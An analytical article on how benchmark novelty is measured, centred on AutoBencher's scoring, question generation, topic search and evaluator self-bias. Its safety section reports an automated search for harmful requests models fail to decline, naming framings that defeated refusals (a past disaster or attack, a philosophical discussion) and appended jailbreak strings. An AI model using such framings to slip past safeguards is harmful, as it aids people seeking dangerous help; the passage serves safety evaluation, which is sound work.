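The choice of prior datasets matters just as much. Adding a prior dataset can never lower the R² of an in-sample fit, so it usually lowers the novelty. If the new dataset itself were added, the regression could give it a weight of 1 and every other dataset a weight of 0, which would make the novelty exactly 0. With that dataset among the prior ones, a second dataset with the same unusual pattern would also score close to 0, apart from sampling noise. A novelty score therefore goes out of date, and one from 2024 shows only how a dataset compared with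 the prior datasets its builders chose at the time.

### Comparing the rankings directly

*The Facade of Truth*, which compares rankings without a regression, averages the new dataset's Spearman correlations with the prior datasets and rescales the result:

novelty = (1 − average correlation) / 2

Dividing by 2 keeps the score between 0 and 1. An unrelated ranking scores 0.5 on average, and an exact reversal scores 1. The five-model example scores 0.15, half its value on AutoBencher's scale, so scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

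The new dataset, MisBelief, gives models a false claim with fabricated evidence and asks how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model with the lowest belief ranks first. The study compared five models on MisBelief and on four prior datasets: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench, SciCode (scientific programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Model | Rank on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and SciCode | Score on HLE (%) | Rank on MisBelief |
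|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 27 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen-turbo | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama3-8B | 5 | 5 | 1 |

MisBelief has a correlation of −0.4 with each of the first three datasets and 0.11 with HLE. The average is −0.27, which gives a novelty of 0.636. *The Facade of Truth* contrasts this with 0.097 for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro ranks the models in the same order as the first three datasets, so its novelty comes entirely from its lower correlation with HLE, on which four of the five models scored 4% or 5%.

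These numbers rest on little data. Three of the four prior datasets give identical rankings, so the average counts one ordering three times. A random ordering of five models would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower with that ordering about one time in four. The result is consistent with MisBelief measuring something that tests of knowledge and programming miss, as its topic suggests, but five models are too few to establish this.

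The regression would have been useless here because, with five models, four prior datasets are enough for an exact fit (N/(M − 1) = 4/4 = 1). An in-sample version of AutoBencher's formula would therefore give both MisBelief and MMLU-Pro a novelty of 0.

Direct comparison also handles reversed rankings more naturally, by treating them as the most novel. But it requires someone to decide which end of the scale is better. If the most credulous model ranked first on MisBelief, every correlation would change sign and the novelty would fall from 0.636 to 0.364. The better direction is obvious for MisBelief, but would be less obvious for a test of how often models decline borderline requests. The regression doesn't require this decision, because reversing the scale only changes the signs of the weights.

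Direct comparison is also weak because it uses only one prior dataset at a time. If an algebra test and a history test ranked models differently, a new test that mixed them evenly might correlate only moderately with each and look fairly novel, even though a regression on both would predict its scores exactly.

### Predicting each benchmark from its peers

In a larger study, *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks for physical AI, meaning models that have to understand real spaces and objects, often to control robots. They predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11, leaving out one model at a time, and defined a benchmark's uniqueness as 1 − R² for these held-out predictions.

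They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Instead of minimising only the squared errors, it minimises

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λΣθ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights of 10 and −10 in the earlier example would be expensive under this rule, so the regression would be much less likely to build a prediction from tiny differences between two similar tests. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average, which would worsen the bias of held-out rankings described above. R² hardly reacts to that bias. If the prior datasets were useless and the regression predicted the average of the other 50 models every time, R² would be −0.04 instead of 0.

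Uniqueness ranged from 0.27 for Where2Place, which asks models to point to a suitable location in an image, to 0.68 for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Navasardyan and Davtyan caution that noise can also make a benchmark hard to predict. The limited number of questions doesn't seem to be the main cause. RoboSpatial, for example, has a uniqueness of 0.65, but sampling error from its 350 questions would account for only about 8% of the variation between models. Other kinds of error are harder to rule out, because the table combines published scores with 159 results from the researchers' own runs.

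BLINK, a test of visual perception across several images, was the most isolated benchmark when judged by rank correlations from the same table. RealWorldQA had the highest uniqueness, but its rank correlations with two other benchmarks were about 0.75. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both include questions about where objects are, were the most similar pair, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Yet EmbSpatial had a uniqueness of 0.54 and CV-Bench only 0.39.

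Outliers may explain part of this. The weakest model on EmbSpatial scored 43.2%, 30 points below the average, and accounts for about 28% of the total variation. If the regression correctly predicts that this model will come last but gives it a score of 60%, R² falls sharply while the rank correlation is unaffected. A benchmark can therefore look unique under R² because one or two models do unexpectedly badly on it, even if it ranks models in the usual order.

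Navasardyan and Davtyan also used the idea to choose a small set of benchmarks. They started with RefSpatial-Bench, which separates the models most sharply, and kept adding the benchmark with the highest value of

spread × (1 − R²)

Here R² is the fit of a regression on only the benchmarks chosen so far. Where2Place had the second-largest spread, but like RefSpatial-Bench it is a pointing test, and the two correlate at 0.86. After RefSpatial-Bench joined the set, three other benchmarks were added before Where2Place. A dataset's novelty falls in the same way when a similar dataset joins the prior datasets. The first four benchmarks supplied 78.5% of the total value of all 12.

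This step used an in-sample fit, which matters less here than it would in AutoBencher's experiments. With four chosen benchmarks, random scores would have an expected R² of 4/50 = 0.08 for 51 models, compared with 4/16 = 0.25 for 17 models.

### Errors in percentage points

A simpler alternative is to report how far the held-out predictions are from the actual scores. BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores is a measure of this kind. In the five-model example, the median held-out error is 10 points. The table compares the measures, using Spearman's coefficient and ordinary regression without a ridge penalty:

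| Measure | Five-model example | Exactly reversed scores | Unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample regression, one minus rank correlation | 0.30 | 0 | Below 1, and lower with more prior datasets |
| Held-out regression, one minus rank correlation | 1.05 | 0 | Around 1 or higher |
| Direct rank correlation, rescaled | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Held-out regression, 1 − R² | 1.24 | 0 | Above 1 |
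| Held-out regression, median error | 10 points | 0 points | Depends on the spread of the scores |

A prediction error in percentage points is easy to understand and shows whether running a test would meaningfully change the estimate of a model. But the error is small whenever the models' scores are close together. If every model scores between 50% and 52%, no sensible prediction will be wrong by more than about two points, even if the ranking is impossible to guess.

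Measures based on ranks have the opposite problem, because near-ties can make the same dataset look highly novel, so a novelty score also needs a measure of spread. AutoBencher uses separability, the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, which is 0.096 for the new test in the five-model example. Navasardyan and Davtyan multiply uniqueness by spread, so a benchmark on which all models perform about the same scores close to zero, even if its ranking is unpredictable. They measure spread with the Gini coefficient, which compares the differences between scores with the average score, so the same gap in points counts for more on a hard test than on an easy one. CV-Bench, with an average score of 82%, has a third of RefSpatial-Bench's standard deviation but only about a ninth of its Gini coefficient.

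## How AutoBencher writes questions and searches for topics

AutoBencher starts with a broad subject, such as economics, and ends with a few hundred questions on one narrow topic, such as Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. In between, it mostly searches for topics on which models do badly. It considers novelty only at the end, when it chooses among the topics it has tried.

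### The objective

AutoBencher gives every dataset description c a score and chooses the description with the highest one:

score(c) = novelty + β<sub>1</sub> × difficulty + β<sub>2</sub> × separability

Difficulty and separability depend only on v, the accuracy vector for the questions on c:

difficulty = 1 − max(v)

separability = mean(|v − mean(v)|)

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model in the pool. The best model scored 86% on MMLU when *AutoBencher* appeared, so MMLU had a difficulty of 0.14.

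The description must also be salient. The user supplies a set S of important topics, and salience is 1 for topics in S and 0 for all others. Salience is a condition rather than a term in the sum, so a topic outside S is excluded however novel it is.

The researchers chose the weights β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and β<sub>2</sub> = 10 to bring the three terms to a similar size. The new test in the five-model example has a novelty of 0.3, a difficulty of 0.40 and a separability of 0.096, so its score is 0.3 + 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.66. More than half of this comes from separability. One extra percentage point of average distance between the models raises the score as much as an extra 0.1 of novelty.

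Separability is in the objective to make the rankings more stable. Without it, the final choice would tend to favour datasets full of near-ties.

However, the separability values in *AutoBencher* don't match its formula. The paper also lists the accuracies of all 17 models, which makes it possible to recalculate them. HumanBench, the human-made baseline, consists of MMLU subjects in the three cases below:

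| Subject | HumanBench, reported | AutoBencher, reported | MMLU, recalculated | AutoBencher, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.062 |
| Economics | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Science | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.134 | 0.093 |

The reported values may come from a smaller group of models with similar abilities. With all 17 models, the order is reversed, and MMLU separates the models better in every subject. In economics, MMLU would also have the higher total score, about 1.76 against 1.46 for AutoBencher's dataset.

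Difficulty and separability conflict here, because making a test harder for the best models usually leaves less room for differences between them and the rest. On MMLU's economics questions, accuracies range from 0.27, close to guessing, to 0.88. On AutoBencher's questions, the best models score only 0.67, and 12 of the 17 models score between 0.48 and 0.62.

The objective for safety tests has no novelty term. It is the share of harmful requests that a model fails to decline, averaged over all models, provided that the topic is harmful.

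### Writing questions with privileged information

*AutoBencher* argues that the simplest way to generate a dataset, asking a language model for questions and answers on a topic, works badly for two reasons. The model may invent wrong answers, and it can't write reliable questions that are too hard for itself, which makes the test useless for stronger models.

AutoBencher gives the evaluator model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) material or tools that the tested models don't have, which the researchers call privileged information. This is meant to make writing a question easier than answering it. For example, a model given an encyclopedia article can ask about details it would not have remembered and copy the correct answer from the text.

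The material depends on the subject:

- For history, economics and science, AutoBencher enters the dataset description into Wikipedia's search function and passes the most relevant articles to the evaluator. The evaluator writes each question together with its answer. The article must support the answer, but the question must also make sense to someone who hasn't read the article.
- For tests in other languages, the evaluator first writes the question and answer in English from an article. A language model then translates both. The order matters because models tend to reason better in English. In an example from *AutoBencher*, a question about the capital of the Tang dynasty becomes a Chinese question with the answer Chang'an and Luoyang.
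- For mathematics, the evaluator writes a question and a Python program that solves it. AutoBencher runs the program and uses the output as the reference answer. To find the derivative of cos(x), for example, the program calls a library for symbolic algebra and returns −sin(x). The tested models have to answer without running code.

Safety tests need no privileged information, because the correct response to a harmful request is always to decline it.

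The quality of this material limits the quality of the test. Machine translation is poor for languages with little written text, so *AutoBencher* concludes that the method can't reliably test models in those languages. A Python program prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it can still solve a different problem from the one in the question. People who checked the generated questions judged about 5% of the answers to be wrong (about 3% in mathematics and economics, and about 7% in history and science).

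*AutoBencher* tested the value of the articles by generating economics questions without them:

| Economics dataset | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| HumanBench | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| AutoBencher with articles | 0.321 | 0.026 |
| AutoBencher without articles | 0.0 | 0.004 |

When the question-writing model worked without articles, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo both answered every question correctly, and the median model scored 95%, compared with 55% when the question writer had articles. The dataset written without articles still had a novelty of 0.27. LM-Examiner, an older system, also has a model write questions from memory. ChatGPT scored more than 97% on LM-Examiner's questions but only about 60% on AutoBencher's.

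These results show that the articles make the questions much harder, but they don't show what kind of difficulty the articles add. Articles contain many small facts, and a model that hasn't memorized a given fact will get a question about it wrong. The science dataset is about the Permian extinction, the most severe known, and one of its questions asks how far below normal the ratio of two carbon isotopes is in buried organic matter. A model could understand the causes of the extinction well without knowing this figure.

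*AutoBencher* suggests that the evaluator's advantage could come from more computing time per question instead of from the articles, or from tasks that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, an evaluator could browse the web at random, note a fact and ask where to find it, since locating a particular fact is harder than browsing.

### The search over topics

When the researchers asked GPT-4 for difficult topics, it tended to suggest well-known ones that were too easy. AutoBencher therefore reports back how hard each topic turned out to be. A run has these steps:

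1. The evaluator proposes five dataset descriptions within the subject.
2. A filter removes descriptions that aren't salient.
3. The evaluator writes 50 questions and answers for each remaining description, using the privileged information.
4. A candidate model answers the questions, which gives an accuracy for each description.
5. AutoBencher adds the descriptions and accuracies to a list. The evaluator receives this list in the next round, along with a request for topics on which accuracy will be low.
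6. After eight rounds, all 17 models answer the questions on every topic in the list. AutoBencher calculates the full score and selects the topic with the highest one.
7. The evaluator writes a larger dataset on the selected topic.

In one example, the list after the first round contains important events in the Second World War (accuracy 0.9), key figures in the industrial revolution (0.93), and the history of science (0.7). A sensible next topic would be closer to the history of science, where accuracy was lowest, than to the war.

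The salience filter for knowledge and multilingual questions requires the topic's Wikipedia article to have at least 500,000 views, a rough proxy for importance. Fordism barely passed, with about 500,000 views, while the article on the Permian extinction had 1.6 million. The researchers judged each mathematics and safety topic themselves. Filtering before step 3 saves money because the evaluator writes no questions for rejected topics. But the published algorithm also leaves rejected topics off the list, so the evaluator gets no information about which kinds of topics fail the filter.

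The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B as candidate models to cover different levels of ability. All three are much weaker than the best models in the pool. The search rounds are therefore used to find topics that are hard for a weaker model, but the difficulty in the final score depends on the strongest model. If a topic on which Mistral-7B fails is easy for Claude 3 Opus, as it may be, the search has moved in an unhelpful direction and the list doesn't show it.

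Eight rounds of five proposals give 40 descriptions, but the cost estimate in *AutoBencher* uses a figure of about 20 datasets per run. The salience filter may have removed the rest.

Step 7 produces 300 to 500 questions, because 50 are enough for a rough comparison of topics but not for a finished test. The standard deviation of the difficulty score falls from about 0.039 with 50 questions to 0.019 with the larger dataset.

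### Where novelty enters

The first seven or eight rounds don't reward novelty. The evaluator receives accuracies from a candidate model, and one model's accuracy isn't enough to determine whether a ranking of 17 models is unusual. AutoBencher considers novelty and separability only in step 6, so it can select the most novel topic it has found but can't search for more like it.

*AutoBencher* justifies this choice by noting that novelty and separability require evaluating every model. This reason is weaker than it seems, because step 6 needs those evaluations anyway. With 20 topics, 50 questions per topic and 17 models, the final ranking uses 17,000 answers. If the models gave these answers at the end of each round, the evaluator could learn about novelty without extra answers. The search would be slower, since each round would have to wait for all 17 models. It might also go wrong more often,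 because novelty scores from 50 questions are noisy and the evaluator could pursue reversals that occurred by chance.

The search does have an indirect effect on novelty. Older benchmarks contain mostly well-known material, so models with similar scores on them may differ in how much obscure material they have memorized. Hard topics may then produce unusual rankings without any reward for doing so. To measure the effect, *AutoBencher* removed the feedback and simply asked the evaluator for salient, difficult and diverse topics. The final selection stayed the same:

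| | HumanBench | Without feedback | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, novelty | 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.39 ± 0.10 |
| History, difficulty | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Economics, novelty | 0.13 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Economics, difficulty | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Science, novelty | 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Science, difficulty | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 |

Feedback made the datasets harder in all three subjects and more than tripled the difficulty in science. Its effect on novelty is less certain, because the differences are only 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04, and the margins of error overlap in each subject. More than half of the gain in novelty over HumanBench was present without feedback, so that part must come from elsewhere in the method, such as the narrow topics, the questions themselves or the final selection.

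In *AutoBencher*'s own figures, the version without feedback has a lower difficulty than HumanBench in science (0.144 against 0.400), although the paper describes it as better on every measure. The full system also scores below HumanBench on separability in mathematics (0.122 against 0.178) and on the listed difficulty of its multilingual dataset (0.113 against 0.606). The often-cited improvements of 27% in novelty and 22% in difficulty match the average differences in history, economics and science alone.

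The search can also end on different topics. In the main experiments the evaluator ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word. At temperature 1, which allows more variation, the economics search ended with trade disputes over rare-earth elements instead of Fordism. The new dataset had a novelty of 0.38, a difficulty of 0.301 and a separability of 0.036, all close to the original values. Many topics apparently satisfy the objective about equally well, so the selection of Fordism is not evidence that it is the largest gap in the models' knowledge of economics.

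### What a run costs

A run uses about 750,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), which cost about 15 dollars at the time. Writing questions takes 576,000 tokens, the candidate model's answers take 147,000, and proposing topics takes 43,000. Testing more topics is therefore expensive mainly because each one needs its own questions.

Evaluating the full model pool costs more than the search. *AutoBencher* estimates 30 dollars and an hour on one A100 graphics processor for the selection in step 6, and another 15 dollars and half an hour for the final dataset. This brings the total to around 60 dollars, while expert-written datasets often cost thousands. GPT-4 marks the answers by comparing each one with the reference answer, which is the slowest part.

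The estimates don't include human work. The researchers judged the salience of mathematics topics by hand and recommend that people check the questions before drawing conclusions from them.

### Whether the evaluator favours its own family

In these experiments, GPT-4 proposed the topics, wrote the questions and reference answers, and marked the models' responses. The pool included two other OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-4's questions favour those two models, both will rank higher than their earlier scores predict, and the dataset will look novel because of this bias. Searching for novelty would make the problem worse by selecting the topics where the bias is strongest.

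*AutoBencher* replies that Claude 3 models often had the best accuracy on GPT-4's questions. It also reports a rerun of the economics experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator. Novelty was again 0.43, difficulty rose to 0.591, and the Claude and GPT families kept the same relative order. In the safety experiments, replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B changed the share of successful harmful requests only from 0.387 to 0.389.

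These replies are weaker than they look. Claude models do not lead consistently in the published rankings. GPT-4 Turbo came first in history, and OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, came first in economics. A model can also benefit from bias without reaching first place. Since Claude models were already ahead on GPT-4's questions, their lead on Claude's questions is little evidence of whether Claude favours its own family. Similar novelty scores don't rule out bias either, because two biased evaluators could produce equally unusual rankings.

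It is more informative to compare each OpenAI model's position on GPT-4's questions with its position on questions by people. *AutoBencher* makes this possible, because it hired crowdworkers to write about 50 questions on each of the same topics:

| Model and subject | Usual rank on HumanBench | Rank on GPT-4's questions | Rank on people's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, history | 1 | 1 | 2 |
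| GPT-4 Turbo, economics | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, science | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, history | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, economics | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | 6 | 6 | 7 |

GPT-4 Turbo did worse on GPT-4's questions than on people's questions in two of three subjects, which is the opposite of favouritism. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on GPT-4's questions in all three, but by only one place in economics and science. The history result might suggest favouritism, because GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from seventh to third on GPT-4's questions and returned to seventh on people's questions.

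### Later evidence on self-bias

Studies since 2025 have measured this bias directly. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate a mathematics test and a language understanding test. They divided each model's accuracy on its own test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, to adjust for the test's difficulty, and subtracted the same ratio for a human-made benchmark. A positive result means that the model did better, relative to the reference models, on its own test than on the human-made one.

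The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on a test, a bias of 0.103 adds about six percentage points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

Yuan and colleagues separated three possible causes by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
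| Writing style | The model rephrased human-made questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model chose the questions, and another model rephrased and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers | The model supplied the reference answers to human-made questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong reference answers had by far the largest effect. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key is likely to repeat it when it takes the test, so it gets credit for a wrong answer while other models lose credit for the right one. Suppose model A answers a question with X 80% of the time and Y otherwise, and model B answers it with X 30% of the time and Y otherwise. Two independent attempts by A agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two by B agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An attempt by A and one by B agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Yuan and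 colleagues proved that, averaged over a group of models, marking each model by its own answers never lowers the expected accuracy.

This problem should affect AutoBencher less, because its answers come from articles and programs instead of the evaluator's memory. This privileged information reduces the main source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found, although AutoBencher's designers introduced it for other reasons. It does not address any bias from the evaluator's style or choice of questions.

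Self-bias can be much stronger when a model also grades answers that have no single correct form. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate all the texts into English and grade the translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program graded the translations, the models still tended to do better on their own texts, but by less.

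The effect nearly disappeared when the models wrote the texts in English. Xu and colleagues think this is because models write varied English but repeat a few patterns in languages they handle less well. AutoBencher's questions start out in English, even for its multilingual tests, and GPT-4 marks responses against a fixed answer. Both facts suggest that AutoBencher's self-bias is closer to the low end of these results.

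Results from other generated benchmarks are mixed:

- Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had eight models write computer science questions in English. GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Zheng and colleagues warn that a family may simply write harder or easier questions. Their data support this in part. On questions with automatically checkable answers, the whole group of models scored about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on those of the other writers, and about 1.5 points higher on GPT's.
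- *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, compared tasks from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with 684 from each. It found no evidence of systematic favouritism, and the three sets of tasks ranked models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91.
- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found almost no family advantage in a test of spotting anomalies in text. None of the four model families came first on its own version.
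- *AutoCodeBench* (2025), which used DeepSeek models to build programming tasks, concluded that its method probably favours that family slightly.
- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use online tools, found an average advantage of only 0.5 points. But GPT-5.4-mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks and GLM-5.1 did 25.5 points better, while two other models did more than 18 points worse.

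Effects on individual models can therefore be large even when the average is near zero, and novelty depends on individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench*, GLM-5.1's score fell from 50.3% to 46.4% without its own family's tasks, which put it level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by combining several generators. The models rephrased one another's questions, compared answers to correct the answer key, and contributed to a joint benchmark that gave more weight to the less biased tests. Across their experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, while token use rose by about 30%. The benchmark's correlation with human-made ones also rose from 0.655 to 0.833. They treat this agreement as a sign of quality, but the builder of a novel test can't, because a test is more novel when it disagrees with existing human-made benchmarks. *AutoBencher*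 also suggests combining datasets from several evaluators, but didn't test this.

A cheaper check is to remove the evaluator's relatives from the model pool and see whether the ranking is still surprising. The ranks in *AutoBencher* allow a rough version, using Spearman's coefficient and keeping the original predictions:

| Subject | Novelty with all 17 models | Novelty without the two OpenAI models |
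|---|---|---|
| History | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Economics | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Science | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Novelty rises slightly in every subject when OpenAI's models are removed, so an advantage for those models can't explain the unusual rankings, even in history, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise looked suspicious. Gemini Pro, which ranked well below its prediction, contributes more to novelty in each subject than any other model. GPT-4's questions could still put another developer's models at a disadvantage, and removing OpenAI's models wouldn't reveal that.

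## The performance patterns that novelty-seeking tests reported

Besides gains in novelty and difficulty, *AutoBencher* reports patterns in individual models' performance. For example, Google's Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth of 17 models on history questions but ranked sixteenth on questions about secret societies.

Newer models have replaced every model in these experiments, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the search on models from 2025 or 2026. The results are useful as examples of what such a search can find, but they don't show how current models perform.

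### Results by subject

The table gives AutoBencher's gain over HumanBench on each measure:

| Subject | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | +0.34 | +0.337 | +0.011 |
| Economics | +0.30 | +0.265 | +0.015 |
| Science | +0.17 | +0.075 | +0.011 |
| *Average of these three* | +0.27 | +0.226 | +0.012 |
| Multilingual | +0.33 | −0.493 | +0.004 |
| Mathematics | +0.60 | +0.128 | −0.056 |
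| *Average of all five* | +0.35 | +0.062 | −0.003 |

The published "27%" is an absolute increase of 0.27 on the novelty scale. In relative terms, average novelty in history, economics and science tripled, from 0.13 to 0.40, and the average rank correlation fell by 31%, from 0.87 to 0.60.

The drops in multilingual difficulty and mathematics separability contradict the paper's statement that the improvements hold in every domain. The multilingual figure comes from a comparison with XOR QA, a seven-language dataset. It may be a misprint, because the first version of *AutoBencher* prints the lower difficulty in bold, as if it were the better result.

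The reported difficulty gain in science may also be wrong, in this case too low. The paper's list of accuracies puts the best model at 0.81 on MMLU's science questions, which is a difficulty of 0.19 instead of the reported 0.40. The average gain in the three subjects, calculated from that list, is 0.31.

Some of this gain probably comes from the question format. MMLU is multiple-choice, while AutoBencher's questions are open-ended, and most questions are harder without options. Yet five of the weaker models did better on AutoBencher's economics questions than on MMLU's. Alpaca-7B scored 0.35 on MMLU's and 0.55 on AutoBencher's, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Difficulty depends only on the best model's score, so a dataset can count as harder even if it is easier for many of the models tested.

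Mathematics has by far the highest novelty (0.84), but the paper describes no pattern there and lists no ranks. The topics it gives are elementary, such as the probability of two events or the order of operations. One question is about the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails, but the best model got fewer than half of the mathematics questions right. The researchers did not prompt the models to work step by step, so the dataset may partly measure how well models calculate without writing out the steps.

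### The named rank changes

*AutoBencher* highlights six results on three topics:

| Model | Topic | Usual rank | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Accuracy, MMLU subject | Accuracy, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Secret societies | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | Fordism | 6 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Pro | Permian extinction | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Claude 2.0 | Permian extinction | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
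| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Secret societies | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Fordism | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The paper's text ranks Gemini Pro sixteenth and OpenChat-3.5 second on Fordism, which differs slightly from its table. OpenChat-3.5's accuracy on Fordism equals Claude 3 Sonnet's to two decimal places.

The ranks exaggerate some of these changes because many models had nearly the same accuracy. The six highest accuracies on Fordism, 0.67, 0.64, 0.62, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.55, match 28, 27, 26, 25, 24 and 23 correct answers out of 42. The other Fordism accuracies also fit 42 questions, and the history accuracies fit 43. The results listed for these two topics therefore probably come from datasets about as small as the 50-question ones used in the search, not the finished ones with 300 to 500 questions. If so, Gemini Pro answered 20 Fordism questions correctly, and three more correct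 answers would have tied it with the five models in places 9 to 13.

The first version of *AutoBencher* also reported that two small models, Mistral-7B and OpenAGI-7B, nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo on questions about the economic impact of COVID-19. The researchers suggested that the large amount of text about the pandemic might explain this. They also noted that small models can match much larger ones on some topics, and that Gemini Pro often does much worse on AutoBencher's topics than on existing datasets. The final version drops this discussion.

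The trend for Gemini Pro deserves more attention than the single topics, because there is no obvious reason why one model should know unusually little about secret societies, Fordism and a mass extinction. The published ranks make it possible to check whether the three datasets share a pattern. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between the orders of the 17 models:

| | Secret societies | Fordism | Permian extinction | MMLU, same subject |
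|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Fordism | 0.70 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Permian extinction | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |

The ranking of models on the secret-societies dataset is much closer to their ranking on the Permian extinction dataset than to their ranking on MMLU's history questions. If the secret-societies dataset had been the only prior dataset for science, the Permian extinction dataset would have had a novelty of just 0.09. AutoBencher counted the two as separate discoveries because it compared each only with MMLU questions on its own subject.

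The rankings are so similar that a better explanation than gaps in knowledge of particular topics is something the datasets share, such as open answers, small facts from Wikipedia, or GPT-4's role as both writer and marker. GPT-4's way of writing questions is a plausible explanation, because when people wrote the questions, Gemini Pro fell far only on Fordism. It would be useful to know that Gemini Pro does badly on GPT-4's detailed open questions, but that is a different finding from the knowledge gaps that the paper reports.

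### Safety tests without a novelty term

AutoBencher searched for harmful requests that models fail to decline over ten rounds, with ten topics per round and ten requests per topic. Ten models failed to decline an average of 38% of the resulting requests, compared with 28% on HarmBench and 8% on XSTest, two human-made safety datasets. The reported improvement of 20% is the average of these two differences. Adding strings of characters designed to defeat a model's safeguards to HarmBench's requests raised the rate on HarmBench to 45%, but this method provides little information about which subjects are risky.

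*AutoBencher* describes two often successful ways to disguise a harmful aim. Every model except Claude 3 had trouble when the aim was presented as a question about a past disaster or attack. Presenting it as a discussion of a philosophical idea worked on all the models.

The rankings shifted even though the objective didn't reward novelty. With HarmBench as the only prior dataset, the novelty would be 0.34 using Spearman's coefficient. The table shows the percentage of requests each model declined, and whether the search used it as a candidate model:

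| Model | Candidate model | HarmBench | AutoBencher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 98.1 | 89.4 | −8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 91.3 | 88.1 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 89.8 | 60.3 | −29.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 84.9 | 57.6 | −27.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Yes | 45.1 | 24.3 | −20.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 82.9 | 49.8 | −33.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 63.3 | 68.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 72.7 | 78.6 | +5.9 |
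| Llama 3 70B | No | 64.0 | 74.9 | +10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 23.3 | 30.7 | +7.4 |

All five candidate models declined fewer requests than on HarmBench, while four of the other five models declined more. The exception was GPT-4o, which is closely related to one of the candidates, GPT-4o mini. Because the search targeted the candidates' weaknesses, models with different weaknesses look safer by comparison. The paper explains the Llama results the same way. Llama 3 8B's rise from sixth place to third is therefore weak evidence that it was safer than GPT-4 Turbo, and a search against Llama models might have reversed their order.

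The knowledge tests show little sign of this effect. Mixtral fell from fifth to seventh on secret societies, a topic found in the search against it. But Mistral-7B rose from eleventh to eighth on Fordism, and GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed sixth on the Permian extinction, although each topic came from the search against that model.

A low refusal rate is also not always a fault. People rated the requests from 1 (safe to answer) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the researchers kept any request with an average above 1. The median was 2.5 for requests from the search against Claude models and 3 for the rest. The raters therefore considered many requests only moderately harmful, and some answers counted as failures may have been reasonable.

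### A component that follows the developer

Gemini Pro's repeated falls raise the question of whether models from one developer share strengths and weaknesses that an overall score hides. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Burnham, found some evidence of this in ordinary benchmarks. Like *BenchScope*, it divided the variation between models into uncorrelated components, each a weighted sum of benchmark scores.

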